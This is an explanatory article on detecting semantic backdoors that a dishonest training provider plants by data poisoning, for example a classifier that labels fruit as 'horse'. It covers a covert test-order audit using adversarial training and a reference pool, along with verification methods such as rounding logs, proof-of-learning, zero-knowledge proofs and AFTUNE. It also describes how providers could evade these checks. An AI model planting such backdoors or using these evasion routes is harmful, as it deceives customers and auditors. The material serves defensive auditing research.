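# Requesting adversarial training from a model provider as an audit test for hidden backdoors

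## What is the test, and what kind of backdoor is it meant to find?

Many organisations pay another company, the provider, to train a machine-learning model using data and instructions they supply. A dishonest provider can add a backdoor during training, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the provider chooses, while the model works normally on everything the customer is likely to try. An outside auditor can look for such backdoors by posing as a customer, ordering a model and examining it.

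Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* and tested it on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. They had a consumer protection authority in mind as the auditor. In their most reliable version, the auditor asks the provider for adversarial training, which means training on inputs altered to make the model err.

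1. The auditor chooses a dataset and fixes the training recipe: the architecture of the model, the optimiser, the schedule, any augmentation of the data, and the loss that training is to minimise.
2. On computers it trusts, the auditor trains a reference pool. Some of these models are clean, trained only on the chosen data, and some are poisoned, with backdoors that the auditor has put in itself. Berta and colleagues normally used 14 of each.
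3. Under a cover identity, the auditor places a test order with the provider for the same training job.
4. The provider trains the model, with or without a backdoor, and returns it.
5. The auditor measures how far the returned model's outputs lie from those of the clean models in the pool, and judges it clean or poisoned.

Nobody deploys the returned model. Berta and colleagues expect subcontractors to place the order so that the provider does not recognise the authority. They want the subcontractors to know what they are taking part in, and they advise the authority to announce publicly that it runs such tests.

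The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/2394* (2017) already lets consumer authorities make test purchases of goods or services, under a cover identity where necessary, and inspect, disassemble or test what they bought. It is more a precedent for this audit test than a mandate, because it defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes a firm that buys model training. An authority would probably have to show harm to the people who use the firm's product.

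### Backdoors, triggers and poisoning

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the threat that the test addresses. A user sends a trainer the design of a network and the training data. The trainer returns the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. The user then measures the model's accuracy on examples held back from the trainer and accepts the model if it reaches an agreed target. A malicious trainer therefore tries to return a model that meets the target but gives different answers from an honestly trained one on inputs with some secret property.

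That property is the trigger. In one of their experiments, it was a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign, which made a street-sign detector identify the sign as a speed-limit sign. The backdoor lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one percentage point, so the model would have passed the user's check.

Gu and colleagues created their backdoors mainly by poisoning, which means they added their own examples, with labels they chose, to the training set. The trainer in their paper could also change settings such as the learning rate, or write the weights by hand. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "poisoning" for any attack at the training stage. The audit test uses a narrower definition, in which a poisoned model is one whose trainer added backdoor examples to the agreed data.

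The usual measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) treats it as the probability that the model gives an input with the trigger the label the attacker wanted. Berta and colleagues compute it as the share of backdoor inputs that activate the poisoned class. Their poisoned models averaged 90 percent after ordinary training on each of their two main datasets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and Imagenette (ten classes from the larger ImageNet collection).

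The success rate needs a baseline because a classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, even an image that belongs to none of them. When Berta and colleagues ran the same backdoor images through their clean models, the rate fell to chance level, about one in ten for ten classes. The backdoor the provider added accounts for the difference between chance and 90 percent.

### Why a semantic backdoor

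The Post-it note is an example of a pattern backdoor, which is triggered by a small, fixed mark on an otherwise normal image. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, gives the example of a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates when a specific symbol is present. The audit test is meant to find semantic backdoors, which are triggered by the content of the picture. For example, one of Berta and colleagues' poisoned models classifies unaltered photographs of fruit and vegetables as "horse".

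Other papers use the term somewhat more broadly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018), a study of models that many users' devices train jointly, proposed a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses green cars that the model labels as frogs. In both cases the trigger is a rare feature within a class the model is supposed to recognize, so the image has a correct label. An image of fruit has no correct label in a classifier of animals and vehicles, because fruit is not one of its classes. Berta and colleagues tested only categories foreign to the classifier, so their results do not show that the test would catch a backdoor triggered by green cars.

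A dishonest trainer has good reason to choose a foreign category. The customer's held-back examples come from the task, so they contain no fruit, and the model's accuracy on them hardly suffers. The more the backdoor images overlap with the real task, the easier the backdoor would be to detect from the model's ordinary performance.

A semantic backdoor is also easier to use than a pattern backdoor, because it works on inputs the attacker never touches. To exploit a pattern backdoor, the attacker must alter the image while the model is in use. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that someone who can do that hardly needs a backdoor, since small calculated alterations will also fool a model without one. In their example, an attacker wants cars to treat a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to doctor hundreds of billboards, whereas a backdoor planted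 during training would affect every car that runs the model. Berta and colleagues list landmarks, vegetation and styles of clothing among the possible triggers.

They also argue that an outsider would struggle to plant such a backdoor by publishing bad data and waiting for someone to collect it, because a person gathering pictures of horses has no reason to collect pictures of fruit. Suspicion therefore falls on whoever made the model. In a test order, this inference is even stronger because the auditor supplied the data.

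Detectors built to find fixed patterns are of little help against semantic triggers. Neural Cleanse and a later tool, K-Arm, reconstruct the smallest change that makes a model assign images to a given class, and report a backdoor if that change is abnormally small. But Sun and colleagues explain that a natural feature, such as the colour of a car, need not be small. NIST also expects semantic triggers to cause trouble for defences that assume a fixed pattern, and cites research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack. The auditor in Berta and colleagues' scheme has the exact data an honest provider would have trained on, which is better than an assumption about the trigger. The auditor can still usefully run pattern detectors on the same returned model.

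### The formal setting

Let $D$ be the agreed training set of pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct label. Let $f(x,\theta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the label. Ordinary training adjusts $\theta$ to minimize the total loss over $D$.

The dishonest provider trains on a larger set,

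$$D_p = D \cup B,$$

where every example in $B$ has the same label $t$. In the fruit case $D$ is CIFAR-10, $t$ is "horse", and $B$ holds the fruit and vegetable pictures from CIFAR-100, a companion dataset with other classes. The provider can follow the recipe to the letter in every other respect. It could also attack several classes at once, but Berta and colleagues concentrated on a single class because they expected the smallest change to be the hardest to detect.

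Adversarial training changes the quantity that training minimises. Its starting point is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered very slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the defence in the form that Berta and colleagues use:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \; \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f(\hat{x},\theta),\,y\big)$$

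The inner maximization finds the altered image $\hat{x}$ on which the current model has the highest loss, among all images that differ from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in any pixel value. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on these images. The number $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). In Mądry and colleagues' version, PGD starts from a random point within the budget around the original image. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for each pixel value whether a rise or a fall would increase the model's error. It then moves every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the harmful direction. If a value has gone further than $\varepsilon$ from the original, PGD sets it back to the limit, which is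 the "projection" in the name. One round of this is

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_j + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x}\,\ell\big(f(x_j,\theta),\,y\big)\Big),$$

with $\Pi_\varepsilon$ standing for the projection. After a set number of rounds the trainer updates the weights on the altered image, paired with its original label, and goes on to the next batch. (The procedure climbs the loss in spite of its name; it is descent on the negative of the loss.)

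Budgets such as 4/255 and 8/255 are fractions of 255 because computers store each pixel's red, green and blue values as numbers from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value rise or fall by up to 8 units, about 3 percent of the range, so a value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. The limit applies to each value separately, and all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture can change at once.

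Berta and colleagues used a step of 2/255 for both budgets, taking three steps with the smaller and ten with the larger. Suppose a value starts at 100, the budget is 8/255 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The first four steps take the value to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

Adversarial training at a budget of 8/255 lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images from 95.2 percent to 87.3 percent. The adversarially trained network was 45.8 percent accurate against a 20-step PGD attack. Adversarial training also takes much more compute than ordinary training, because every update requires several extra passes through the network to build the altered images.

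Adversarial training does not remove a semantic backdoor. A provider who poisons the training data replaces $D$ with $D_p$ in the formula, so the model also learns to label slightly altered pictures of fruit "horse". No picture of a pear lies within 8/255 of a picture of a horse, so the inner maximum never brings the two into conflict. The attack success rate stayed close to the accuracy in the poisoned models that Berta and colleagues trained adversarially. The auditor requests adversarial training because it tends to make poisoned models easier to tell from clean ones.

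### What the auditor must have

The auditor needs the complete clean dataset to build the reference pool. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the test therefore can't be used on services that train on the provider's own private data.

The authority also needs to know the training recipe. A customer who rents virtual machines with standard software can specify it. With a more automated service, the provider makes many of the choices, and Berta and colleagues assume that the authority could learn the details through other channels. That is a big assumption about a commercial service, so it is safer to test providers whose customers set the recipe themselves.

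Finally, the auditor needs the weights of the returned model. Some comparisons require only the model's raw output scores on ordinary test pictures, but others use inverted inputs, which are pictures the auditor generates from the model itself. For these, the auditor must compute gradients through the network and read its internal layers, which wouldn't be possible if the provider kept the model on its own servers and only answered queries.

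In exchange, the auditor, unlike an ordinary customer with a real task, can choose a dataset and an architecture on which backdoors are easy to detect.

### New models and existing models

Checking whether a provider poisons a new model it trains to order is different from checking whether an existing model contains a backdoor. Gu and colleagues treated these cases separately in 2017, with one scenario in which the user commissions the training and another in which the user downloads a finished model from an online repository and adapts it. Berta and colleagues tested only commissioned training.

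The auditor of an existing model usually has much less information. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), for example, assumes an auditor who receives a trained model, does not know its training data, and has only a small set of clean examples. This auditor can fine-tune the model with little compute but cannot retrain it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight language models, whose weights anyone can download. Without the original data and training recipe, neither kind of auditor could build the reference pool that Berta and colleagues' verdict depends on. Their experiments do not settle whether requesting adversarial training can help with a model that already exists.

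The distinction also limits what a test order can reveal about the provider. A clean result concerns one model, made for a customer the provider had no particular reason to attack. It is not direct evidence about the models the same company has trained for a bank or a carmaker, or about those it offers ready-made. Berta and colleagues accept that a provider who suspects a test can leave the backdoor out. Even if an unsuspecting provider poisons one job in ten at random, a single test order has a 90% chance of receiving a clean model, in which even a perfect detector would find nothing.

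## Why can the auditor not repeat the training and compare the two models?

Two honest runs of the same training job usually end with different weights, so a difference between the auditor's model and the returned one wouldn't show that the provider had departed from the order. Berta and colleagues assume that a provider can't guarantee an exact repeat, or can do so only at a high cost. If training always gave the same result, the auditor could train one model on exactly the data and recipe it gave the provider, and any difference in weights would show a departure. The auditor in their scheme trains 28 small models for comparison, so it could easily train one more.

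### Where the differences come from

Some of the randomness in training is deliberate. Training software starts from random weights and shuffles the data before each pass. Many recipes also crop or flip images at random, or switch off random parts of the network during training (dropout). The software draws these choices from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. An auditor who knows the seed can usually reproduce them. However, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh found in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) that a standard random-number function gave inconsistent values for long inputs even with the same seed, and they had to write their own version of dropout.

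Rounding is harder to control. Computers store most of the numbers in a network with a fixed count of significant digits and round the result of each operation to fit, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, illustrate this with a toy format that has only one significant digit, in which 11 rounds to 10:

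$$(7+4)-5 \;\to\; 10-5 = 5, \qquad\quad 7+(4-5) \;\to\; 7-1 = 6$$

Real formats keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller, but training involves an enormous number of additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each large sum among thousands of threads that run in parallel. In some operations, each thread adds its share to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of the additions depends on timing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese language model, gives this as a typical reason training runs can't be repeated exactly.

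Hardware and software libraries also introduce differences. GPUs with different numbers of computing units divide the same sum into different pieces. Libraries offer several algorithms for convolution, the main operation in many image classifiers, and may time them at the start of a session and pick the fastest, which can be a different one when the machine is busy. When Schlögl and colleagues ran one trained classifier 33 times on a single GPU with the same input, the software used six sequences of algorithms and produced four distinct outputs. Across 75 hardware platforms, they found up to 26 distinct outputs for the same model and input.

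These deviations are tiny in a finished model's outputs. In an example from Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel chips gave the label "shirt" a confidence of 0.98742348 and an AMD chip gave it 0.98742346. The deviations can grow during training because each update starts from the weights that the previous one produced. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, then repeated the training with the same initial weights and the same batches. The two sets of weights ended up 0.955 times as far apart as those of two models trained independently. After a single step, the figure was 0.001.

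Jia and colleagues then switched on the deterministic operations in PyTorch, a widely used training library. The distance fell to 0.569, but training became much slower and accuracy dropped by more than one percentage point. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, the setting didn't reduce the distance. Three years later, Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but training on three types with the same software, seed and deterministic settings still produced three different models.

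### What a dishonest provider gains

If the auditor repeats the training on a different GPU from the provider's, nearly every weight will differ from the returned model, even if the provider was honest. The size of the difference may not help much either, since in Jia and colleagues' experiment an honest repeat ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. A provider who adds backdoor images can therefore blame the hardware for the changed weights.

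The auditor therefore has to test whether the returned model differs from clean models by more than clean models differ from one another. This takes more than one clean model, so the auditor trains a reference pool. Berta and colleagues gave each clean model in the pool a different seed for the initial weights and the shuffling, to imitate the freedom an honest provider has. The verdict is then a statistical judgement, and the auditor may flag a clean model or miss a backdoored one.

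The auditor could try to reduce this freedom by fixing the seed in the training recipe. Srivastava and colleagues found that changing the GPU type moved a model's weights and outputs much less than changing the data order did, so a fixed seed might bring honest models closer together. But Jia and colleagues' figure of 0.955 suggests that the gain could be very small.

### Making training repeatable

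A more thorough solution is to rewrite the GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation, so that they always add numbers in the same order. An auditor with the seed, the same software and the same type of GPU could then reproduce an honest provider's weights to the last bit.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for the same GPU with a library that fixes the order of operations on all hardware. A customer can then send one job to several providers. If the results disagree, an arbitration procedure determines which is right, and the customer gets the correct model as long as at least one provider is honest.

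Fixing the order of operations slows computation, because fast kernels adapt the order to the workload. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an influential set of deterministic kernels, released in 2025 for running language models, reduced throughput by about 61.5 percent, and that later engineering cut the loss to about 34 percent. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a loss of about 20 percent for matrix multiplication alone. DeepSeek's engineers made their whole training process repeatable and describe the overhead as minimal. *CertiSum* (November 2026) reports bit-identical training in a four-bit number format across different platforms and different ways of dividing the work among processors.

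Berta and colleagues' assumption is therefore becoming less true, at least for providers that adopt such software, but it probably still holds for many commercial services. *OVIG* (2026), which appeared in the same month as the DeepSeek report, describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems tuned for speed.

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to get identical results without fixing the order of operations. The provider and the auditor both train in 64-bit precision and round the output of each layer to 32 bits. This removes most of the discrepancies, which begin in the last digits, but two GPUs occasionally produce values on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In a lower-precision example of theirs, the sum of 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2, computed in 32 bits and then rounded to 16, is 23.390625 in one order and 23.375 in another. The provider therefore logs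 which way it rounded values close to a boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions when its own rounding differs. About 20 to 25 corrections per training step were enough.

The provider also stores hashes of the weights at regular intervals. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the data changes. If the auditor's final hash differs from the provider's, a binary search through the earlier ones finds where the two runs first differed, which gives the auditor specific evidence to show a court. The method reproduced models exactly across three types of GPU, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. It made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the provider and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The classifier's logs take up 96 megabytes per step after compression, so its full run of 100 passes through CIFAR-10 would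 fill about 7.5 terabytes.

A dishonest provider could falsify some of the rounding decisions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would only let it choose among models trained on the correct data, so it couldn't plant a backdoor of its choice.

### Checking a record of the training

Repeating a whole training run is practical for a small classifier but not for the largest models. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that routinely repeated training runs would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. Several methods therefore check only parts of a training record that the provider keeps.

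In Jia and colleagues' proof-of-learning, the provider saves the weights at intervals during training, along with the settings, a list of the examples in each batch and a hash of those examples. The auditor picks the intervals with the largest changes in weights, reruns each from its saved starting point, and accepts the record if the results match the saved weights within a tolerance. Rounding errors grow little over such short intervals, and saving the weights about once per pass through the data was frequent enough.

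This method was designed to catch a different fraud, in which someone claims a model they did not train. A provider who plants a backdoor does all of the training and adds to it. The provider might also escape attention by keeping the extra changes small, since the auditor reruns only the largest changes. Srivastava and colleagues cite several later studies that forged such training records by exploiting the method's tolerance.

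Choi and colleagues wanted to establish which data a model had learned from. In their scheme, the provider hands over the data, the code and the saved weights, and must compute the random seed for training from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one bit of the data changes the initial weights and the order in which the model sees the data, so the provider can't easily find a second, innocent-looking dataset that leads to the same model.

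The auditor next checks whether each checkpoint, or saved version of the model, has memorised the data the provider says it used just before saving it. Language models have a lower loss on text they have just trained on than on comparable text they haven't seen. Choi and colleagues ran this test on language models with 70 million to one billion weights, and it exposed fabricated checkpoints and missing data. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough to detect the memorisation, and took about 1.3 percent of the compute used for training.

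But backdoor examples are extra data, and the auditor can't test for memorisation of examples it doesn't have. Rerunning a segment of the training can reveal that data was added. In one experiment, this detected a 5 percent addition of computer code to a single segment of ordinary web text. But a provider who added a modest amount to only a few segments would escape detection, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The method is therefore a poor substitute for the audit test, although it could show that a provider had left out part of the agreed data.

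### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A provider can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor, without revealing the weights, that it carried out a computation correctly. But these proofs are slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network of ten million weights.

Proofs have become faster for fine-tuning with small adapters, where the provider trains a few added weights and leaves the large model unchanged. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31.2 seconds for one twice the size. Proving 10,000 steps with the smaller adapter would take almost two days, but a laptop could check the final proof in about a fifth of a second.

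*zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proving time of only 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, because it leaves out the calculation of gradients and updates. The provider commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the proof establishes how well the model does on it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) puts such proofs in a separate class from those that cover every update. The difference matters because a poisoned model also does well on ordinary inputs, so it would pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the text.

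With secure hardware, the auditor trusts a chip instead of checking a mathematical proof. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs known code and signs a statement confirming which code it ran. It has limited memory and runs slowly. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that training the image model ViT-Large entirely inside one took 31 times as long as normal.

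AFTUNE trains on ordinary GPUs and uses a secure processor only for spot checks. It divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network over a few training steps. During training, the provider sends the customer hashes of the values at the edges of each block. Afterwards, the customer picks blocks for the secure processor to recompute. The provider must commit to the hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will pick.

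AFTUNE made training 11 to 28 percent slower for Qwen3-14B, a language model with 14 billion weights, and 18 to 36 percent slower for Llama-3.1-8B. The provider also had to store 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples for Qwen3-14B.

Unlike Choi and colleagues' tests, AFTUNE can detect added backdoor examples. The customer has hashes of its own data, so a block that used other data won't match. The chance of detection depends on which blocks the customer checks. With 10 percent of the training examples poisoned, Jin and colleagues calculated that checking a random 20 percent of all blocks would catch the provider 36 percent of the time. Checking half as many blocks, but only ones where data enters the network, would raise this to 98 percent. A provider who poisoned fewer steps would be harder to catch, unless the customer checked every input block. The guarantee also depends on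 the secure processor, because an attacker who breaks into it can make false results look genuine.

### Choosing between proof and a covert test

A provider that wants its customers' trust can offer this kind of evidence with every job. Unlike a test order, the evidence is about the model the customer will actually deploy. For a small model, rounding logs give the strongest result if the provider will share everything with an auditor. AFTUNE is more practical for fine-tuning a large model whose weights the provider keeps secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are best suited to small adapters, especially when the customer doesn't want to rely on an auditor or a chip maker.

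A covert test is for providers that offer no such evidence. It uses only the service they already sell. A customer who asked for rounding logs would stand out and might reveal the audit.

Asking for deterministic kernels is less suspicious, because ordinary customers have reasons to want them. The DeepSeek report recommends deterministic training for debugging. An auditor could therefore write a fixed seed and deterministic kernels into the training recipe and rerun the job on the same type of GPU. If the weights matched exactly, the auditor would know that the provider had added nothing. A mismatch would prove little, since a different software version could cause it. The auditor could still compare the returned model with the reference pool.

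## How does the auditor reach a verdict on the returned model?

The auditor judges the returned model poisoned if its outputs on a set of pictures differ from the clean models' outputs by more than a threshold. The auditor sets the threshold using the reference pool, where it knows which models contain a backdoor.

Berta and colleagues tried five sets of pictures, five measures of the difference on a single picture, and four ways of combining those differences into one number. After testing all 100 combinations, they chose to measure each difference by the cosine distance between logits and to combine the differences by taking their standard deviation. The best set of pictures depended on whether the provider was trying to hide the backdoor from this test.

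### Building the reference pool

The clean models in the pool differ only in their random seeds. Berta and colleagues mostly used ResNet-18, a fairly small 18-layer image classifier. Ordinary training took at most 100 passes through the data. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took the equivalent of 400 passes, and 70 percent of the images in each batch came from a set of one million that another model had generated. An auditor who copies this procedure must also send the provider the generated images, because they are part of the agreed data.

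For each poisoned model, Berta and colleagues chose the class to attack and the foreign category at random. For CIFAR-10, the category was one of the 20 groups of classes in CIFAR-100, such as fruit and vegetables. For Imagenette, it was another class from ImageNet.

They excluded the category that activated the chosen class most strongly in a clean model. For the class "truck", this would probably be one of CIFAR-100's vehicle groups. A clean model would already label many of those pictures "truck", so training on them might hardly change its behaviour. The auditor would then have a "poisoned" reference model that was almost impossible to tell from a clean one.

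The auditor doesn't know which trigger a dishonest provider would choose, so its own backdoors are only examples. It has to assume that the provider's backdoor would shift a model about as far from clean models as these examples do. A provider who added only a few dozen poisoned pictures might cause a smaller shift, and the threshold could be too high to detect it.

Other detectors need different reference models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) calibrates a detector for language models with clean models alone. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019) trains a second classifier to sort models into clean and poisoned from their outputs on a set of optimised patterns. According to Berta and colleagues, classifiers of this kind need more than 1,000 example models. Their own method needs fewer than 30, probably because the auditor only has to fit one number, the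 threshold.

Even so, they estimate that an adversarially trained pool costs about 100 times as much as a single model. The auditor only has to train the pool once and can then use it, with the same threshold, to test any number of providers, as long as the task stays secret.

### Choosing the pictures

Outputs are easier to compare than internal layers. In a classifier's output, each position stands for the same class in every model, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) explain in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*. The neurons in an internal layer have no fixed order, so two models can do the same thing with different neurons.

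However, outputs show a difference only on the pictures the auditor tries. Two models can agree on every photograph of a horse and disagree on every photograph of a pear. Berta and colleagues call the chosen pictures the distance test set, and they compared five:

- **Training:** the pictures on which the auditor trained its clean models.
- **Test:** pictures from the same classes that the auditor kept out of training.
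- **Adversarial:** the test pictures, altered to make the model under examination err.
- **Inverted:** pictures that the auditor generates from the model under examination, in a way that should bring out a backdoor.
- **Random:** noise, with every pixel value drawn at random.

The training and test sets contain no fruit, but they may still reveal a fruit backdoor, because a model that has learned to label fruit "horse" may also score ordinary pictures slightly differently. In experiments without an evasive provider, Berta and colleagues found the test and adversarial sets the most useful, and the training set and random noise less so. One possible reason is that all the models fit their training pictures closely, so their scores on those pictures differ less.

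To build the adversarial set, the auditor runs PGD on each test image for ten steps of 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The auditor leaves out the projection step, so a pixel value can change by as much as 0.1, or about 26/255. This is more than three times the largest budget Berta and colleagues used in adversarial training.

Klabunde and colleagues explain that such comparisons assume similar models have similar gradients, so an alteration that fools one model tends to fool the other. If a backdoor has changed the returned model's gradients, pictures altered to fool it may affect the clean models differently, making the outputs diverge.

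The tool ModelDiff also uses this idea. For each picture, it measures how similar a model's outputs are before and after an adversarial alteration. It then compares two models' lists of these similarities. Berta and colleagues tested ModelDiff as a replacement for their own distance and found that it worked reasonably well, though not as well as their best settings. They rejected another tool, IPGuard, which identifies stolen models by their labels for inputs close to the boundary between two classes. Those boundaries move a great deal when only the initial weights change, so two clean models would look unrelated.

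### Generating inverted inputs

An inverted input is a picture that the model confidently assigns to a class even though it doesn't look like real examples of that class. If the model has a backdoor that labels fruit as "horse", a picture of fruit fits this description for "horse". The auditor might therefore produce something like the trigger without knowing beforehand what the trigger is.

The method uses the last two layers of the classifier. The final layer produces one raw number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities that add up to one:

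$$f_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The layer before the logits produces a longer list of numbers that summarises the picture. Berta and colleagues call this list the feature representation and write it as $h$. The final layer computes the logits $Z(h)$ from it.

**Step one: find a representation.** The auditor picks a random training picture $x$ with label $y$ and computes its representation $h$. It then searches for a different representation $h^*$ that gives class $y$ a high probability:

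$$h^* = \arg\min_{\hat h}\Big[\gamma\,\cos(h,\hat h) \;-\; \mathrm{softmax}\big(Z(\hat h)\big)_y\Big]$$

Here $\cos(h,\hat h)$ is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first term penalises a representation that resembles the real example, and the second rewards confidence in the class.

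The number $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. Berta and colleagues chose 0.1, which gives much more weight to confidence. If the representation points in the same direction as the real one, turning it until the two are at right angles improves the objective by 0.1, the same as raising the class's probability from 0.8 to 0.9.

**Step two: find a picture.** The first step can choose any numbers, so there may be no picture with exactly the representation $h^*$. The auditor looks for one that comes close. It uses a second network, the generator, which turns fixed random noise into a picture $g(\varphi)$ that depends on the generator's weights $\varphi$. The auditor trains these weights to maximise

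$$\gamma\,\cos\big(h(g(\varphi),\theta),\,h^*\big) \;+\; f(g(\varphi),\theta)_y$$

The weights $\theta$ of the examined model stay fixed. The first term brings the picture's representation close to $h^*$. The second again rewards a high probability of class $y$, in case an imperfect match to $h^*$ has lowered it.

After 1,000 training steps, the auditor keeps the picture if the model gives class $y$ a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, it starts again from another random training picture. It repeats this until it has ten pictures for every class, which makes 100 in total for a model with ten classes.

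The auditor could adjust the pixels directly, without a generator. However, Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) point out in *Deep Image Prior* that a direct search may find unnatural images, on which a network can behave arbitrarily. The auditor would learn little from such an image about a backdoor meant for real photographs.

Ulyanov and colleagues found that the structure of a convolutional generator favours natural-looking pictures even without training on any. They started with random weights and trained the generator to reproduce one image. It learned a natural photograph much faster than noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. With enough steps it could reproduce noise as well, so they usually stopped early.

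An untrained generator is also better for an audit because it hasn't learned any images, so any fruit-like shapes it produces probably come from the model under examination. When Berta and colleagues inverted a CIFAR-10 model with the fruit backdoor, the pictures for "horse" looked like fruit. A person could inspect these pictures for a hint of the trigger, but the verdict doesn't depend on anyone recognising it.

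Berta and colleagues also compared the full two-step procedure with simpler versions that optimised the pixels directly, merged the two steps into one, or inverted the network without searching for an unusual representation. On models that a provider had trained to evade the test, the full procedure did better at almost every setting.

Inverted inputs take more computation than ready-made test pictures. The auditor needs a new set for the returned model and one for each of the 28 pool models, so that the threshold is based on the same kind of input. For a ten-class task, the auditor has to make 2,900 pictures and train a separate generator for each. It can reuse the 2,800 pictures for the pool models in later tests.

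### Measuring the difference on one picture

The auditor now runs two models on the same picture and measures how far apart their outputs are. Let $f^1$ and $f^2$ be the probabilities from the two models, and $z^1$ and $z^2$ their logits. The table gives the five distances Berta and colleagues tried, with results for two invented pairs of outputs from a three-class classifier. The similar pair has logits (5, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 1), and the different pair has logits (5, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 5).

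| Distance | Formula | Similar pair | Different pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\sum_i f^1_i \log f^2_i$ | 0.17 | 4.97 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_i f^1_i \log (f^1_i / f^2_i)$ | 0.04 | 4.84 |
| Cosine distance of probabilities | $1 - \dfrac{\langle f^1, f^2\rangle}{\lVert f^1\rVert\,\lVert f^2\rVert}$ | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Cosine distance of logits | $1 - \dfrac{\langle z^1, z^2\rangle}{\lVert z^1\rVert\,\lVert z^2\rVert}$ | 0.03 | 0.96 |
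| Label difference | 1 if the predicted classes differ, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cosine distance of logits turned out to be the most reliable across the two main datasets. To compute it for the similar pair, the auditor multiplies the logits class by class and adds the results, which gives 5×4 + 1×1 + 0×1 = 21. It then divides by the lengths of the two lists, √26 and √18, whose product is about 21.63. The similarity is 0.97, so the distance is 0.03:

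$$1 - \frac{21}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{18}} \approx 0.03$$

For the different pair, the sum is 5×0 + 1×1 + 0×5 = 1, and the product of the lengths is 26. The distance is therefore 1 − 1/26, or about 0.96.

The label difference is easy to understand but loses a lot of information. Both outputs in the similar pair favour the first class, so the distance is zero even though the models differ in confidence. Accurate models also can't disagree often about labels on ordinary pictures. Klabunde and colleagues note that the share of disagreements can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. If both models are 94 percent accurate, they can differ on at most 12 percent of the pictures.

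Probabilities contain more information than labels, but softmax makes the outputs of two confident models look almost the same. For example, if one model gives the logits (12, 3, 0) and another gives (12, 0, 3), both assign the first class a probability above 99.98 percent. The cosine distance between their probabilities is about one hundred-millionth, while the cosine distance between their logits is 0.06. The logits still show that the models disagree about the second most likely class, and a backdoor might cause this kind of disagreement on ordinary pictures. This may explain why logits worked better, although Berta and colleagues chose them because of the results and offer no theory.

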